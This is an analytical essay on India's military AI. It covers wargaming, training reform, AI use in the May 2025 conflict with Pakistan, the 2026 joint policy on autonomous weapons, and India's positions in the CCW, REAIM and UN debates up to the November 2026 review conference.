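China is the main reason for urgency in this work. In *Beyond Cyber Fires and Ukraine*, Bommakanti (2023) warned that China's Strategic Support Force could combine cyber attacks, electronic warfare, satellites and AI in a conventional war with India. China dissolved that force in 2024 and divided its work among new forces, but kept the capabilities. In the special report's cyber chapter, Karthik Nachiappan finds that India has concentrated on defending its own networks and lacks a coherent doctrine for cyber warfare.

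Manoj Joshi measures India's gap with China and the United States in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. India had about 38,000 in early 2026, compared with hundreds of thousands in China and millions in the United States. These are national totals, and he accepts that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one. He advises India to choose a few capabilities that could deter China rather than compete with it in every area.

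### Wargaming and training

Rawat's paper is about how officers prepare for decisions through wargames, in which one team plays its own side, another plays the enemy, and each responds to the other's moves. He finds that India's services hold wargames mostly in war colleges and only occasionally among political leaders and senior commanders. The navy was the first to adopt software-based games, in 2019. Ministries and intelligence agencies also keep information from one another, so political and military leaders may enter a crisis with different assessments.

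He proposes games in which AI generates scenarios and suggests moves while people make the decisions. These games would let the services test new weapons and plans before war, and would leave a record for later study. He expects them to predict events better than traditional games do.

The American projects he cites offer only modest support for that last claim. One of them, Gamebreaker, used commercial video games. Its methods may suit tactical games with fixed rules, but it is unclear whether they would work for strategy, where the rules are uncertain. In another, players preferred to interpret the AI's advice themselves rather than adopt it wholesale, which supports his case for keeping people in charge. He acknowledges that India lacks the data such games need. A model trained on poor information about Pakistan could make a bad plan look well tested.

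When Rawat wrote, the army's planned simulation centre, WARDEC, was still at the concept stage. The army has since released software under that name to support commanders' decisions, according to Indian Defence Industries' *Army Releases Indigenous WARDEC App*. It has also held a wargaming seminar with universities and companies, so at least part of his advice matches the army's plans.

Ankush Banerjee (2025), in *The Case for Civil-Military Fusion to Enhance India’s Military Training Ecosystem*, thinks military training schools are too closed to outsiders. Serving personnel do most of the teaching, although universities and companies know more about AI. Military officers and civil servants do not train together in large numbers until the National Defence College, after more than 25 years of service. Technical specialists also change posts too often to build expertise.

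His main remedy is a Defence Empowerment Bill that would require publicly funded universities to reserve places for military personnel. He would also set up defence research centres at universities, bring academics into military schools for two or three years, and create a secure training network for all three services. Scholarships would recruit students as civilian specialists for at least ten years, exempt from the usual rotation. In *Amid Changing Nature and Character of War*, an ORF paper from February 2023, Upadhyay had already called for commanders who understand technology well enough to find new uses for it.

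Secrecy makes it difficult to bring civilian researchers into military AI work. Banerjee proposes binding outside researchers with non-disclosure agreements and the Official Secrets Act. A Carnegie Endowment analysis suggests similar measures, along with background checks and security clearances, to overcome what it calls "security-phobia". These measures would let more civilians see military problems, but researchers who cannot publish have less reason to join, and companies can offer AI specialists better pay. Reserved university places would help officers learn but do little to persuade civilians to work with the armed forces.

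### AI in the 2025 conflict with Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought from 6 to 10 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Kashmir. India called its campaign Operation Sindoor. That October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the fighting, said AI tools had improved surveillance, intelligence and precision targeting. He mentioned software for collating electronic intelligence, weather forecasting and Trinetra, a program that helps give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. Manoj Joshi thinks the operation significantly validated the army's plans.

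Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, goes further and calls Indian AI "pivotal" in speeding up decisions, limiting casualties and preventing escalation. Sareen relies heavily on press reports to describe the fighting, and acknowledges that few public studies assess how Indian military AI performs in combat. Sareen also writes that India reported no significant damage to its air or ground assets, but General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, acknowledged in a Bloomberg interview on 31 May 2025 that India had lost fighter aircraft.

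Officers have named particular programs, which is good reason to believe that India used AI. The evidence that AI changed the outcome is much weaker. To test that claim, outsiders would need to know what the software recommended, how often it was wrong and what commanders would have done without it. The tools Sahni described helped people gather information and choose targets, so even if they worked as well as he said, their success would not show that India could safely let a weapon choose its own targets.

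An earlier claim has the same weakness. In February 2026 Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana said the army had used predictive AI to counter a Chinese advance at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Yogesh Joshi had written in the special report that American intelligence made possible India's response to a Chinese incursion that month. They could both be right if Indian software analysed American data, but neither man separates what the software contributed from what the intelligence did.

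### Trustworthy AI and the 2026 policy

In October 2024, General Chauhan and the head of DRDO, the state defence research organisation, launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. It sets criteria for military AI and ties safeguards to the level of risk. Under the framework, systems should be reliable, robust, transparent and able to withstand attempts to deceive them. India cited the framework at the United Nations in October 2026, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

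These tests are sensible and address Vats's concern about errors. But a reliable weapon can still be unlawful, for instance if it consistently attacks anyone carrying a rifle, so India would still need a legal review, which Ray's proposed committees could conduct. DRDO's independence is also in question, because it develops AI for the armed forces and helped launch the standards for judging it.

The headquarters that coordinates the three services issued the joint policy of 2026. The policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis, according to Pubby (2026), *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, in The Economic Times. It also calls for close work with industry and universities, as Banerjee had. Mondaq reports that a parliamentary committee has confirmed that DRDO and state-owned companies are researching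 such weapons.

The policy gives the services a common statement on AI, which fills part of the gap that Bommakanti found in 2021. It also promises "meaningful human oversight", a looser term than "meaningful human control" because an operator can oversee a weapon without having time to stop it.

A month before Pubby's report, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief at the same headquarters, asked which decisions must stay with commanders and which they can leave to algorithms. Business Standard (2026) reported that he insisted that human judgment and command authority remain paramount. If this means that a person must approve every attack, the weapons would not be autonomous under the American or Red Cross definitions. If the services want weapons that fit those definitions, they will need another form of oversight, such as limits on where a weapon may operate or a supervisor with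 time to stop it.

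## India's position on international rules, and what ORF authors say of it

India supports continued talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva but has called a binding treaty premature. It voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on them in 2023 and has not joined the declarations from the REAIM summits on military AI. Trisha Ray gave a largely sympathetic account of India's position in 2020. In 2023 she criticised both the international talks and the reasons Indian policy papers give for adopting military AI. In November 2026 the members of the CCW agreed to spend two years drafting an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding, an outcome close to what India had asked for.

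### Ray's three camps

Ray divided governments into three camps in her 2020 essay for Seminar. The absolutists wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, and a campaign group counted 30 such governments in October 2019. Twelve laissez-faire states, including Russia, the United States, Britain and Israel, opposed a treaty. The regulators wanted rules that would still allow development, and Ray placed India among them.

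The absolutists wanted a ban for different reasons. Pakistan, which in 2013 became the first country to call for one, worried mainly about harm to developing countries without the technology. Zimbabwe and Chile thought it inhumane to let a machine decide who lives, and Morocco feared an arms race. Chile also joined Austria and Brazil in proposing a treaty on human control, which Ray uses as an example of the regulators' approach, so Chile fits both camps.

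The regulators also disagreed about whether to negotiate binding rules. Austria wanted to, while India warned against "premature" prohibitions. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from MP-IDSA, an institute funded by India's defence ministry, likewise puts India in a middle group but finds that it leans towards the view that existing law is enough. On a treaty, India has been closer to Russia and the United States than to Austria.

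Ray calls India's stance "ambivalent by design". India wants weapons that could help it against its neighbours and does not want weapons rules to hold back its young AI industry. It also has to answer to voters. In a 2019 Ipsos poll, 50% of Indian respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, the highest share of any country surveyed, and 37% opposed them. The poll was conducted online, and many Indians did not have internet access at the time.

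India's own description of these weapons, which it gave in Geneva in March 2019, would leave it a lot of freedom. It listed five characteristics:

- working independently after launch until the final phase
- navigating and adapting to changes in the surroundings
- telling friendly forces from enemy ones
- making decisions instead of following pre-programmed instructions
- learning, so as to cope with unfamiliar situations

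If a weapon had to meet all five, India's radar-hunting Harpy would probably not qualify, because its makers chose in advance what kind of signal it looks for. Ray sees the description as a natural result of India's wish to protect innovation.

### Ray on responsible military AI

In a 2023 article for ORF, Ray, by then deputy director of its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, repeated a common complaint that consensus in Geneva produces a "tyranny of the minority". She blamed Russia and the United States for stalling progress since 2019, and added that the other states disagreed on what they wanted. She did not count India in the minority, although India voted that December against opening a second discussion in the General Assembly, where no single state could block it.

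Ray was also unimpressed by two voluntary texts from 2023, the first REAIM declaration and an American political declaration on military AI. She found few new rules in them beyond calls for soldiers to understand AI better, for auditable systems, and for safety mechanisms and attention to how systems fail. Her criticism that they offered little new is fair, but a commitment to study failures would be useful even if the idea was old, and she had recommended in 2018 that India analyse the possible failures of every military AI system. Ray accepted that the texts could be a starting point if governments moved beyond "signalling".

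She also criticized the argument, common in Indian policy papers, that India needs military AI to catch up with China. She wrote that ethics becomes an afterthought when a government aims to outcompete a rival. She asked whether drones ease a border conflict or make accidental escalation more likely, and whether uncrewed systems help build peace in a country whose main conflicts are internal. She thought some military problems had no technological solution.

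The article is more cautious than her 2018 paper about what machines could do for India. China's lead is still a good reason for India to study what Chinese forces could do, but it does not show which systems India needs. Buying the same systems as China could leave India's particular weaknesses in place.

### The three REAIM declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, each of which has produced a non-binding declaration.

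| Summit | Declaration | Main requests to states | Endorsements | Superpowers endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | AI literacy, auditable systems, safety mechanisms | Nearly 60 | China and the United States |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Human involvement in developing and using military AI, international cooperation | About 60 | United States |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training | 45 by July 2026 | Neither |

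Support for the 2026 text grew slowly. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed it on the day. The total reached 40 by the end of the month, and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 45 in July.

Delegates told Waldersee that the fall was partly due to tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some governments hesitant. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Yet the 20 principles in the text are mild. They encourage states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

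RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the declaration with the five core recommendations of an international commission set up through the REAIM process. It finds that governments left out three of them: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

The American declaration calls for a responsible human chain of command, rigorous testing, and approval by senior officials for high-consequence systems. It has 58 signatories, according to MP-IDSA, and India is not one of them. The signatories held one full meeting, in November 2024, and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. RSIS reports that all this work paused after the US administration changed in January 2025.

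India endorsed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 REAIM text, according to *AI in Warfare*, an article from CENJOWS, the armed services' think tank. The article describes India's approach as "wait and watch". The evidence for 2026 is weaker, but *Military AI Governance*, a page from the exam-coaching company DICS, describes India's approach to the latest text as a "strategic abstention".

The CENJOWS article argues that India should take part while the rules are still at an early stage. Otherwise it may have to seek changes later, as it did with nuclear agreements. Bedavyasa Mohanty gave similar advice in his 2016 ORF brief. The case for joining is stronger because the declarations are voluntary and require little that India has not already endorsed in its own statements. India might reasonably worry that a voluntary text will become a standard that others expect it to meet, but it would have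 more influence over that standard if it joined. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

### India's record at the United Nations

In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, in which it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons and put the subject on its agenda for 2024. India voted against it. Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024) explain in *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that India thought the resolution would duplicate the work in Geneva. The United States also wanted to keep the main talks there but voted in favour. India could therefore have defended the Geneva talks without opposing the resolution.

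India has been more willing to discuss military AI in general at the UN. A year later the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which led to another collection of views, and India submitted *AI in the military domain and its implications*. In it, India supports regulating the development, deployment and use of military AI, provided that the rules cover applications and not the technology or its components. That goes further than Mohanty, who wanted to leave development unregulated. India also calls human judgement and oversight essential.

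In October 2026, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that India had co-sponsored the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI, IANS reports. The exchanges took place in Geneva over three days in June 2026 and covered topics from terminology to the next steps for diplomacy. According to RSIS, they have not yet produced specific points of agreement.

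In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the use of AI in the systems that command nuclear forces. The resolution lists dangers such as technical faults, hacking, shorter decision times, and people's tendency to trust a machine's advice. It calls on states to keep humans in charge and publish policies saying so. India abstained, according to Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. India nevertheless promised human control in February 2026, when its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons.

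Ballawar, who used to work with India's foreign ministry, thinks India abstained because the resolution did not reflect the concerns of nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That fits India's past conduct, but it is Ballawar's interpretation, not an official explanation. Misri's promise is valuable, but it covers only India's use of its own nuclear weapons, so it would not apply to the conventional network Ray proposed in 2018 to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

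### India's reasons and the objections to them

India argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient because it regulates what weapons do, whatever technology they use. It cites lasers as an example, since a CCW protocol bans those designed to blind people but armies can use other kinds. Yet states adopted that protocol in 1995 as a new, binding rule on one type of weapon, before such lasers had spread, and India has joined it. The example therefore supports a protocol on autonomous weapons at least as well as it supports relying on existing law.

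A better version of India's argument is that outsiders would find it much harder to check compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons than with one on blinding lasers. Blinding lasers cause a distinctive injury that a treaty can name, but a missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer chose the target. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have to regulate how an army makes its decisions.

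India has also insisted that states agree what these weapons are before negotiating. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN repeated in its *Statement by India at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2024) that a common understanding, through definitions or characterisations, was critical. India cites as a warning the general convention on terrorism that it proposed in 1996, which states have never adopted because they cannot define terrorism. But governments avoided that problem by concluding treaties on particular acts, including one on terrorist bombings in 1997 and one on the financing of terrorism in 1999. They could do the same for autonomous weapons, for example by banning those that target people.

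The claim that a treaty is premature has weakened with time. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that such weapons "are already a reality", and India's armed services formally embraced them in their joint policy of 2026. It is difficult to argue that it is too early to regulate weapons that armed forces already include in their planning.

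MP-IDSA gives a strategic reason for India's caution. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals and has long refused treaties that it thinks would restrict it more than others. It rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons, but joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which apply the same ban to everyone. By that standard, India could accept a treaty on autonomous weapons if it also bound China and Pakistan. The obstacle would again be checking that they complied.

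Landmines are a closer precedent. India refused to join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of its border with Pakistan, but accepted a CCW protocol that restricts them. In October 2026 Sehrawat said India had met its obligations by making all its anti-personnel mines detectable and producing no undetectable ones, IANS reports. India has accepted binding rules on the design of a weapon it wanted to keep, in the forum it prefers. A protocol that allowed autonomous weapons but required certain safeguards would follow the same pattern.

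### The Geneva talks from 2023 to September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members gave their expert group three years to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding its legal form. The group met for 30 days in total under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who revised a single text as governments commented on it. In den Bosch warned in March 2026, according to Le Poidevin of Reuters, that some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere if the CCW failed to agree.

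The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Governments gave their views on it at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. For the first time, the group had agreed on a characterisation of LAWS, although Italy expected negotiators to refine it later. The report also requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the weapons comply with the law, and includes measures on risk and accountability.

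Consensus required concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. Brazil said the final text no longer mentioned the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for their use to be traceable, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker. These omissions matter because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can hardly judge whether an attack is lawful.

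Governments then disagreed about what to do next. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for several more years and more meetings.

India called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the coming conference to endorse them. It wanted the group to have enough time to keep deliberating, and to become a place where states compare how they apply the elements at home. It also warned against creating parallel mandates or stigmatising new technology. India had previously said that governments needed a common understanding of these weapons before they could make rules. After governments agreed on a characterisation, India still asked for more deliberation, which suggests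 that the lack of one was not its only objection.

South Africa, like India, opposed moving the talks out of the CCW, but it wanted negotiations to begin at once. Its position shows that India's preference for the CCW does not require delay. Singapore made the familiar argument for waiting, that a binding treaty would achieve little without the states that have the most advanced weapons.

### The November 2026 review conference

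Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That would have been a majority of the 128 members in a vote, but it was not enough under the consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covered the weapons.

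The members reached a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, a word the members chose because some countries objected to "negotiate". The members will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the group has drafted it. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work should clarify which weapons the law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

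The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The new mandate goes further than the last one because the group must now draft an instrument, not only its elements. But the states that resisted a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

The outcome suits India well because the talks stay in the CCW, no rule yet limits what India may build, and the group has at least two more years. It also reduces, for now, the risk MP-IDSA had identified, that the issue would move to the General Assembly and a majority there would write a treaty without India. But the mandate is more ambitious than the continued deliberation India had requested, and India will have to take positions on a draft.

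### How far India has helped write the rules

India has helped write the norms within the CCW, as Mohanty advised. It chaired the expert group and later supported the 2026 elements. It has been much less active in the REAIM process, where middle powers have had the most influence.

Mohanty also wanted a lasting definition of meaningful human control, but India has done little to develop one. Its statements are clearer about what rules should avoid, such as stigmatising technology or restricting access to it, than about what they should require. India says human judgement is essential, but it does not say how long an operator should have to stop an attack or what the operator should know about the target. Ray expected in 2020 that India's engagement would help shape rules in its interest while keeping its citizens' trust. So far, that engagement has mostly protected India's freedom to develop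 the weapons.

India has a chance to propose something more specific in the next two years. In September, France listed subjects the group still needed to work on, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and methods of testing. India could draw on its own framework for testing military AI. Other governments would take an Indian proposal on legal reviews more seriously if India first committed to reviewing its own weapons.
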